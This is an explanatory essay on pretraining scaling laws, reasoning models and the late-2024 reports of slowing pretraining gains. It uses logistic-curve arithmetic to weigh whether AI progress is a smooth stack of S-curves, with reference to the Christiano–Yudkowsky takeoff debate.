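# Reasoning models, the pretraining slowdown of 2024, and whether AI progress is a series of S-curves

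## Pretraining, reasoning models and the debate over continuous progress

Reasoning models are AI language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Two months later, several news organisations reported that the older method of training ever larger models on ever more text was bringing smaller gains than the companies had expected. AI systems kept improving nonetheless. Some observers concluded that AI progress resembles Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip, because the gains from each method eventually level off but new methods keep overall progress going. Evaluating this view requires understanding what the methods do and what people in the debate mean by "continuous" progress.

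### Pretraining and its loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and code, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. It learns grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming them in, to the extent that they help with prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as the training of a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. On this view, most other techniques merely harness the intelligence the compressor already has.

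Pretraining lowers a score called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged with the same quantity for the other predicted tokens. To use invented numbers, if the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.30 and "chocolate" 0.10, the negative logarithms would be 3.00, 1.20 and 2.30, and the loss would be their average, 2.17. If a better model gave "chocolate" 0.20 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the loss would be 1.94.

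Developers measure this on text that the model has not seen. The numbers depend on the choice of text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns against comparing them across companies. Loss also does not measure what a model can do. Raschka finds that it tracks perceived performance surprisingly well, but nobody has a formula for converting one into the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two main figures in the debate described below, remarked in November 2026 that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

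What researchers can predict is the loss itself. A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates it to the resources used, and for pretraining the formula is a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used for training, where model size and the amount of data increase together. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to measured results, and α is small.

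For example, if α = 0.1 and units are chosen so that the removable part of the loss is 1.00 at a computing budget of 1, it falls to 0.79 at a budget of 10, 0.63 at 100, and 0.50 at 1,000. The first 9 extra units of computing reduce it by 0.21, the next 90 by 0.16, and the next 900 by 0.13. Returns diminish from the first step, even when the law holds perfectly. On logarithmic axes the removable part falls along a straight line, which makes the diminishing returns harder to see.

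The claim that "larger runs bring smaller gains" is ambiguous. It could mean that the scaling law is working as usual, that loss has begun to fall more slowly than the law predicts, or that loss is falling on schedule but the abilities customers want have stopped improving with it. A company's results will also flatten over the years if it stops making its runs much larger, even if nothing is wrong with the method.

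### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions of the same kind, as in an exam paper. Companies therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. For some years, the main purpose of post-training was to turn the base model into a polite and useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning (RL) on people's ratings of its answers.

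RL for reasoning instead rewards the model for correct results on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that led to correct results and lowers that of the others. Because no one has to write example solutions, the method can in principle teach lines of reasoning that were rare or absent in the pretraining text.

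RL needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of 64 attempts will contain a correct one only about 6 per cent of the time, and otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. At one success in twenty tries, the figure is 96 per cent. A stronger base model therefore makes RL more productive. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, post-training as letting the model access it, and the surrounding software as letting the model apply it. Pachocki, in an interview that The Decoder summarised, also treats reasoning models as the product of two stages, with pretraining coming first and supplying a "world model", a sort of internal map of reality.

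Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. One can use more of it by letting the chain of reasoning run longer, so that the model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, or by sampling several answers and choosing among them. A company pays for training once per model, but for test-time compute with every question. Training and test-time compute also reinforce each other. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, responded early to the news reports with *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, which points out that a model that reasons for longer gets more answers right, making further RL easier.

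### Two views of continuity

The argument about whether AI will advance gradually predates all of these methods. It goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson, who expected something like another industrial revolution, debated Yudkowsky on a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the history. The version relevant here began with "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

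Under a test proposed by Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The research group AI Impacts quotes this test and a second version, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with three or four per cent today. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 per cent of human output, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to push that past a doubling.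 This takeoff just barely counts as slow, although AI output rises from about 1 to 300 per cent of human output in five years.

Progress can therefore be continuous, in the sense used in this debate, and still be very fast. In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Astral Codex Ten discusses in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, progress is gradual throughout, yet AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years.

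Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. If both claims hold, the worse version comes first and the world has already changed by the time the better one arrives. Anyone able to raise a huge sum for a system that could take over the world would have found it worthwhile, six months earlier, to raise half as much for one that merely earned enormous profits. Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons were an exception. The evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors looks like another, but evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build industries, whereas AI developers select for usefulness all the time. He also expects jumps in areas where few people have tried. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was far better than earlier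 programs because a large laboratory had entered a field of small projects, and he thinks this cannot easily happen in an industry that spends hundreds of billions.

Yudkowsky disputed the second claim in a September 2021 reply, and MIRI (2021), the research institute he co-founded, published the transcript that November. He argues that a precursor may contain 95 per cent of the technology but have far less than 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but have never built a space programme. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 successors and runs away if each produces 1.001, though the two designs hardly differ. Yudkowsky argues that one can always find some quantity that changed smoothly, but it may not be the one that mattered. He also doubts that investors will already be funding the decisive approach,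 because inventions such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane often came from odd prototypes at the edge of a large field.

Yudkowsky expects business roughly as usual until a sudden end, while Christiano expects smooth growth that becomes overwhelming. Both will extrapolate a straight line for the near future, so it is hard to tell from ordinary years which of them is right. A change of method is one of the few occasions when their predictions might differ early.

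Christiano expected a new method to start out weak, while the old one still contributed more. Discussing how AI output would overtake human output, he explained that if y grows faster than x, the slope of x + y changes rather quickly around the crossover, but the total does not jump. Yudkowsky asked him whether the graphs had jumped when researchers adopted the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano answered that they had not really, and that the transformer had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with making models larger. Yudkowsky, however, thought a new method might supply a missing ingredient, and a system that did little without it might suddenly do a great deal.

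Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast to disagree on. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The usual rule for scoring such forecasts favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is some evidence for his view but too little to settle their wider dispute.

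### From GPT-4 to the published loss data

The events that the argument draws on fall within less than four years.

- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, its first reasoning model.
- **November 2024:** News organisations report disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, tells Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining have plateaued.
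- **December 2024:** OpenAI announces o3, the successor to o1, and releases it the following April.
- **February 2025:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.5, a much larger base model without o1's reasoning training.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases GPT-5. It probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because the company had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.
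- **November 2026:** OpenAI publishes the pretraining loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### The argument under test

Together, these events suggest an argument for expecting continuous progress. The Centre for Future Generations made an early version of it by analogy with the car industry, where improvements to combustion engines had slowed just as hybrid and electric cars were entering the market. The argument has three premises about the past and a fourth about what to expect.

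1. Pretraining slowed.
2. Reasoning training, meaning RL on checkable tasks together with the test-time compute it makes useful, is a separate curve with its own rise and its own eventual ceiling.
3. The total stayed smooth while the one took over from the other.
4. So progress can be expected to stay continuous, because a further method will take over when this one levels off.

Each of the first three is open to doubt. Cotra and colleagues calculate that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so 2024 did not mark a permanent ceiling. If RL depends on the quality of the base model, as the arithmetic of rare successes suggests, the pretraining and RL curves are not fully separate. Whether progress looks smooth also depends on which measure one plots.

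The first three claims, if true, establish a smooth record, meaning a past trend without a large jump or a long stall. The fourth depends on robust continuity, the stronger claim that the trend would have stayed smooth even if reasoning training had arrived two years late or had not worked. The Centre for Future Generations expected progress to continue but did not make this stronger claim, and it thought the change of method made the future rate of progress harder to predict.

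## What an S-curve is, and when a series of them looks smooth

In the premises about the past, each method follows an S-curve, meaning that it improves slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off near a ceiling. If AI progress is the sum of these curves, its smoothness depends on when each one begins, how long it takes and how much it adds, and we can work out how with one formula.

### The logistic curve

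The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w))

Here y is the level reached at time t, L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and w is the width, measured in units of time. At the midpoint the curve is at half its ceiling and rises fastest, at a rate of L/(4w). Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4w, or about 26 months if w is six months.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the S-curve with the growth rule y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial proportional growth rate. Growth starts out nearly proportional to the current level, as with dividing bacteria, but the factor (1 − y/L) shrinks as y approaches the ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the factor is 0.99 and growth is practically exponential. At 50 per cent, the proportional growth rate is half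 its initial value, and at 90 per cent it is a tenth. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) recounts that demographers were the first to use the curve and that researchers have since fitted it to crop yields, tumours and epidemics. The paper then models AI development as several logistic processes.

### Time, computing power and users

People plot S-curves on different axes, and a curve that flattens on one set of axes may not flatten on another. The simplest kind plots performance against time, such as the world airspeed record by year.

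Another kind of S-curve plots performance against effort. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture presents the best-known version, Foster's S-curve, in which research on a design improves performance slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the design nears a physical limit. The limit for sailing ships was the power of the wind. The lecture describes the curve as a tool for asking questions, such as which performance measure to plot, and "not a magic forecasting tool".

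In AI the effort is usually computing power, and researchers usually plot it on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a score equals C/(C + 100), where C is computing power. The score is 9 per cent at C = 10, 50 per cent at 100 and 91 per cent at 1,000, which makes a logistic curve on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis the same scores do not form an S, because each extra unit of computing power adds less than the one before. Researchers have fitted a curve of this general form to RL. To convert a curve against computing power into a curve against time, one must know how fast spending grew. If spending stops, progress over time goes flat at whatever level the method has reached.

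The third use concerns adoption, where the ceiling is the number of people or firms that might ever use a technology. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled adoption records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found their S-shapes remarkably alike. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating total stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. If the number of users follows a logistic curve, for example, the number of new users per year starts to fall at the midpoint, when only half of the eventual users have adopted the technology. A chatbot could run out of new users while its abilities were still improving quickly, so adoption curves are not direct evidence of what a technology can do.

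### When the ceiling belongs to the test

Many AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. This score has to level off at 100%, even if the model's underlying ability keeps improving.

METR's time horizon illustrates this exactly. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) restates METR's formula for estimating it as p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where p is the chance of success, h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task, β sets how sharply success falls off with length, and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. If the horizon grows exponentially, ln h rises in a straight line, so p for a task of fixed length follows a logistic curve in time.

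Suppose β is 1, so that p = h/(h + t), and the horizon doubles every seven months, the pace METR first reported. On tasks that take a person one hour, a model scores 10 per cent with a horizon of about seven minutes, 50 per cent with a horizon of one hour, and 90 per cent with a horizon of nine hours. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 44 months. Over the next seven months, the horizon doubles to eighteen hours but the score rises only to 95 per cent, so someone who saw only the score would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

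### Adding curves together

Now take an endless series of logistic curves, all with the same ceiling and width, whose midpoints lie a time T apart. Each adds L in the end, so the total climbs by L every T on average. Its rate at any moment is the sum of the slopes of the separate curves:

rate(t) = Σ (L/4w) · sech²((t − nT)/2w), over all whole numbers n

The function sech² equals 1 at a curve's midpoint and falls quickly on both sides, so the total rises fastest when one curve is at its midpoint and slowest halfway between two midpoints.

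With T = 4w, the fastest rate is 1.14 times the average and the slowest is 0.86 times, a ratio of about 1.3. The total differs from a straight line by at most about 2 per cent of one curve's height, which no one would notice in noisy data. With T = 6w the ratio is 2.8, and with T = 8w it is about 7 and the total looks like a staircase.

When the midpoints are 4w apart, the old curve has reached 88 per cent of its ceiling halfway between them, and the new one has reached 12 per cent. When they are 8w apart, those figures are 98 and 2 per cent, so the total barely rises for a while. The total looks smooth only if each curve begins before the last has levelled off. As a rule of thumb, the new curve should be about a tenth of the way up by the time the old one is nine-tenths of the way.

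Real methods would not arrive so regularly. The table starts from a series with T = 4w and changes one curve at a time. It gives rates as multiples of the original average.

| Change to the series | Fastest rate | Slowest rate | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 0.86 | Nearly a straight line |
| One curve, and all after it, 4w late | 1.14 | 0.14 | A stall, after which the total stays one curve's height below the old trend |
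| One curve twice as high | 2.14 | 0.86 | A jump, after which it stays one curve's height above |
| One curve 4w early, rising together with the one before it | 2.07 | 0.20 | A jump and then a stall, which brings it back to the old trend |

If w is six months, the late curve arrives two years behind schedule, and progress runs at less than half its usual pace for a little over two years. Robust continuity has to rule out this case. A smooth record shows that the curves arrived in time, but the same methods would have produced a stall if one curve had been delayed.

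The doubled curve still takes 26 months to climb from 10 to 90 per cent, so its "jump" is two years of progress at about 1.8 times the usual pace. A curve's top speed is L/4w, where L is its height and w its width, so a sudden leap would take a much narrower curve. Yudkowsky's missing ingredient would be a tall, narrow curve, and timing the other curves well would not smooth it out.

### Multiplying them instead

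Equal S-curves add up to a straight line, but METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. For a stack of S-curves to explain exponential growth, each method must multiply the total by a similar factor. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic axis, so the same spacing rule applies. Suppose each method eventually makes the horizon ten times as long, and its contribution follows a logistic curve on that axis. Midpoints 4w apart then give tenfold growth every 4w, with only a slight wobble.

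Ge and colleagues build a model of this kind with two components, the abilities of the base model (b) and reasoning (r). They write a reasoning model's horizon as h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r), where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants to fit. Both b and r are logistic functions of the reasoning model's release date. They multiply b and r because reasoning training needs a strong base model to work on. They consider this realistic but say it still needs substantial work to validate.

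They also prove a theorem about the simpler case of multiplying k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, every curve is growing exponentially, so the product's proportional growth rate is k times that of a single curve. This rate drops each time a curve levels off. With four curves, it falls from four times a single curve's initial rate to three, two, one and finally zero. The product climbs steeply for most of this time and can look exponential, but on a logarithmic axis it bends downwards from the first midpoint onwards. Exponential growth therefore continues only if new methods keep being added, even when the midpoints are perfectly spaced.

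### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

We can rarely estimate a method's ceiling from its first few years, so it is hard to say when the next method is due. Far below the ceiling, the bracket in the growth rule is close to 1 whatever L is, so early data are enough to estimate the growth rate but almost nothing else.

Suppose two logistic curves start with the same exponential growth, but one has a ceiling of 10 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When pure exponential growth would have reached 0.1, the curves are at 0.099 and 0.100. When it would have reached 1, they are at 0.91 and 1.00. They don't clearly separate until it would have reached 10, when they are at 5.0 and 9.9. If measurements are off by 10 per cent, they can't show the hundredfold difference in ceilings until the lower curve is almost a tenth of the way to its ceiling.

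That example assumes that both curves are logistic, which makes them easier to tell apart. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Even perfect data from below a level of 0.5 would not show whether a curve's ceiling was 1 or 5. They also simulate two epidemics, in populations with different immunity and incubation periods, whose case numbers match for 18 days and then diverge widely.

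The errors also tend to be underestimates. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) generated 10,000 noisy logistic curves for each condition and fitted a logistic curve to the early part of each. When the data covered only the first 5 per cent of the rise, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 of the true one. The underestimate persisted until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent, even though the fit assumed the right kind of curve and the right kind of noise. Over a short stretch, fast growth towards a low ceiling looks much like slower growth towards a high one. A more common fitting method had a smaller median error but was very unstable, and the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

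Marketing researchers had already encountered this problem in models of adoption. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. Sandberg and colleagues find that curves fitted to early data tend to put the midpoint near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level.

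Something similar happened with AI. Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the last of them from November 2025, and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so this left room for at most one more doubling after that date. The curve fit the existing data much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, though they note that the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimised different errors. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's plot continued to show exponential growth up to its last point, Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts their forecast first in a list of cases where people predicted too early that a trend would level off, ahead of repeated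 forecasts that solar power would soon stop accelerating.

Ge and colleagues meant their curves to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not as firm predictions, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their two-component model lacked the single curve's early ceiling. It put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so models released before then do little to test it. However, the reasoning midpoint was more than six months beyond the newest model in the data, where such estimates are least reliable.

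### One curve or several

A more basic difficulty is that we can't tell from a trend how many methods it contains. Ge and colleagues use two components but acknowledge that one could be split further into data engineering, network architecture, and the algorithms for pretraining and for post-training. Someone else might count all of deep learning as one method that has not levelled off yet. Both descriptions fit the same record, even though curves keep levelling off under the first and none has under the second.

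When midpoints are only 2w apart, the total's fastest rate exceeds its slowest by about 0.4 per cent, so one steady process and an endless series of short-lived methods would look the same on a plot. Enough small logistic curves of different heights can also approximate almost any rising trend, including one with bends. A speed-up can be explained as the arrival of a large curve, and a slowdown as a delay before the next one. Describing progress as a series of S-curves therefore doesn't predict whether it will speed up or slow down.

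The same question applies to older technologies. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as "3-4" generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. The vague number is fair, since one could count each major engine redesign separately. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) instead treats long-run improvement in every technological field as a noisy exponential, with Moore's law as the most famous case, and holds that S-curves describe only short stretches of it.

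The claim that progress is a stack of S-curves can be tested if someone lists the methods before looking at the trend and then measures each one separately. Each method needs an input that a developer can vary while holding the others fixed. Pretraining and RL easily meet this condition, because a company can give the same base model more or less RL, or give the same RL to different base models. Such experiments could also show how the two methods combine. If their contributions add, a given amount of RL should lengthen the horizon by the same number of minutes on a weak base model as on a strong one. If they multiply, it should lengthen the horizon by the same factor. If the factor itself grows with the quality of the base model, as the arithmetic of rare successes suggests it might, the two curves are not separate on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

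Each method also needs its own ceiling. The gains from increasing one input should run out while increasing the other still helps. The choice of measure matters here too, because two methods that both stop at 100 per cent on the same benchmark may have reached the benchmark's limit rather than their own.

Finally, returns to the old method should fall below what its scaling law predicted before the new method takes over. Diminishing returns alone are not enough, because they occur even when the law holds. If a company finds something better first, it will move its money, and the old method will stop improving for lack of funds rather than because it reached a limit. Both causes can also act together. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because ramjets reached their limit and because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the economic and regulatory will to develop anything better was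 lacking.

The November 2024 midpoint for base models cannot pass this last test because Ge and colleagues estimated it from release dates and task results, without data on pretraining spending. Determining whether pretraining had begun to yield smaller gains or companies had merely found a better use for their money requires evidence about the large training runs themselves.

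## The reports of late 2024 that larger pretraining runs were disappointing

The three main reports of disappointing pretraining runs appeared within five days of each other in November 2024. The reporters relied mostly on anonymous employees and had no figures for pretraining loss. Pachocki did not release OpenAI's figures until two years later, so outsiders had to judge pretraining from these accounts and from one very large model, GPT-4.5.

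### Three reports in five days

The Information, a technology news site, published the first report on 9 November, about Orion, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. According to a summary by Dataconomy, Orion matched GPT-4 after 20 per cent of its training, though another summary, *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, puts the figure at a quarter. It then improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI employees said that Orion was better with language but not reliably better at tasks such as coding.

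They partly blamed a shortage of good training text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that OpenAI created a "Foundations Team" in response and trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1. One employee saw a risk that Orion would resemble those older models.

On 11 November, Reuters followed with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which named Ilya Sutskever as a source. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found the company Safe Superintelligence, said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three anonymous sources also described delays and disappointing outcomes at laboratories trying to outperform GPT-4. Sutskever's remark carried weight because he had been an early advocate of scaling. But he offered no measurements, and his new company, which had much less money than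 OpenAI, was working on an alternative.

Bloomberg's report of 13 November, which NDTV republished, covered three companies. Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target and struggled with coding questions unlike those in its training. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, did better on evaluations than the previous version, but one person said the improvement was smaller than it should have been, given the model's size and cost.

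### Five things that "slowed" can mean

The reports bear on at least five different claims, and they support some more strongly than others. Commentators often treated them as evidence for a single claim, that scaling had stopped working.

| Claim | The Information | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stopped following the scaling law | No evidence | Sutskever may have meant this | No evidence |
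| Loss followed the law, but useful ability did not | Weak gains in coding | Disappointing outcomes, without test results | Weak gains in coding; Gemini below expectations |
| Good text ran short | Employees blame this | States that easily accessible data is exhausted | Two people blame a lack of code to train on |
| The gain no longer justified the cost | Orion may cost more to run | Mentions the high cost of runs | Claude 3.5 Opus gained too little for its size and cost |
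| Particular runs went wrong | No evidence | Hardware failures and power shortages | Delays, without a technical cause |

The account of Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to showing that a model fell below the trend, because its anonymous source took the model's size into account. But the account rests on that one source and concerns evaluation results, which can be disappointing even when loss falls as predicted. The reports contain better evidence that ability lagged, at least in coding, but they can't establish that loss was still following the scaling law.

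Weak coding and a shortage of training text may be the same problem. If most of the extra text is ordinary prose, the model will get better at predicting prose, and its average loss can fall as expected while it learns little more about programming. More computing power would then do less to improve the abilities that customers were paying for.

Sutskever gave the best-known version of the data argument at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. He said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He called data the fossil fuel of AI. He thought existing data could still take AI further, according to a Verge article on the talk reposted by Low (2024). He predicted a limit on data but did not present evidence that loss had already flattened.

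According to a 2022 paper known as Chinchilla, a developer makes the best use of four times as much computing power by doubling both the size of the model and the amount of training text. The text needed therefore grows with the square root of computing power, or about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase and 10 times for a hundredfold one. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites reports that GPT-4 trained on 13 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, a run with ten times the computing power would need about 41 trillion tokens, and one with a hundred times would need 130 trillion. These figures are rough because the paper only tested models of up to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

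A company that lacks the text can put more of its computing power into a larger model instead, but a larger model costs more every time someone uses it. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* cites a June 2024 paper that forecast the text would run out between 2026 and 2032. Hu and Tong's statement that companies had already exhausted the easily accessible data is hard to reconcile with that forecast, unless the good text was running out well before the rest.

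Of the five explanations, hardware failures are the least worrying for the future of pretraining, because a company can repair a cluster and try again. But Hu and Tong describe them as a general risk of large runs and do not tie them to a particular model's results.

### The denials

Company leaders rejected the idea that progress was ending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall" on 14 November, Business Insider reported. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used in training, was also optimistic, according to *Nvidia's boss dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* (2024). In December, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Laws* (2024) mocked forecasters who had used any negative report to declare the end of scaling.

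Altman's post is compatible with all five claims, since OpenAI could expect further progress from o1 even if pretraining had stalled. Two weeks earlier, he had told a Reddit user that the company was prioritizing o1 and its successors, and that limited computing power made it hard to launch many things at once. In a follow-up article, The Information attributed the decision to prioritize o1 to slowing improvement in GPT models, but a shortage of chips could have led to the same decision.

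At a conference that month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that nothing he had seen was out of line with the trends he had observed for years, according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. Another participant thought that using large clusters to train on internet data had hit a wall but that AI progress had not. Amodei had been more guarded on a podcast a little earlier, where he called the scaling laws empirical regularities, said he would bet on them continuing without being certain, and listed a shortage of data among the things that could derail progress. All of these executives had money at stake, and so did Sutskever, who took the other side.

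### How large a gain the scaling law predicts

The first report centred on a comparison between Orion's gain over GPT-4 and GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically used about a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation. Orion's increase was probably closer to ten times, so the comparison does not show that the scaling law broke.

Suppose the exponent α in the scaling law is 0.05. Then the two increases multiply the removable part of the loss by these factors:

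10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent

100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79, a cut of about 21 per cent

If GPT-3's removable loss was 1.00, GPT-4's would be 0.79 and Orion's 0.71. The first step reduces the loss by 0.21 and the second by less than 0.09, so Orion's gain should be about two-fifths as large as GPT-4's. To match the earlier reduction, OpenAI would have needed about 400 times GPT-4's computing power. For any positive exponent α, a tenfold increase in computing power that follows a hundredfold one brings less than half the reduction.

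Better methods get more out of each unit of computing power, which enlarges both steps. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as tmychow assumes, and each step includes two years of such gains, both steps become 16 times larger. Orion's reduction in loss would then still be only about half of GPT-4's.

The 20 per cent figure is also less informative than it sounds. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's computing power, the first fifth used twice as much as GPT-4. Finishing the run would multiply that amount by five, which would cut the removable loss by another 8 per cent. Dataconomy argued that Orion was unlikely to surpass GPT-4 by much because the early part of training brings the fastest improvement, but this is true of any run that follows a power law.

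This arithmetic can explain why the public found the step small. It is a weaker explanation for disappointment inside the companies, because their researchers knew the scaling laws and could predict the loss. They could not predict as reliably how much coding ability or commercial value a given reduction in loss would bring.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said in an announcement, which Thompson reproduces, that it would be the company's last model without a chain of thought.

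Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power GPT-4.5 took. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's system architect as saying that the company was aiming for a tenfold jump and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also estimates a tenfold increase, from five times as many parameters and twice as much text. If that is right, OpenAI increased the model's size more, and the amount of text less, than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

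In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that, the run took between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5 to 23 times the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI's database estimates for GPT-4. The database's estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 6.4 × 10^25, three times the GPT-4 figure, but it is given with low confidence. It appears to be based on the model's benchmark scores. If so, it can't be used to judge whether those scores were as high as the computing power warranted.

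OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, its everyday model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
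| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored four times as high in mathematics. These are large gains for a model without reasoning training. They don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI had also improved its post-training. But GPT-4o had benefited from a year of improvements since GPT-4, so the comparison understates GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4, its predecessor in size.

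Yet o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and at fixing software, and it was far cheaper. GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. That was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, though only two and a half times the launch price of the basic version of GPT-4. By 2025, customers were used to prices falling quickly.

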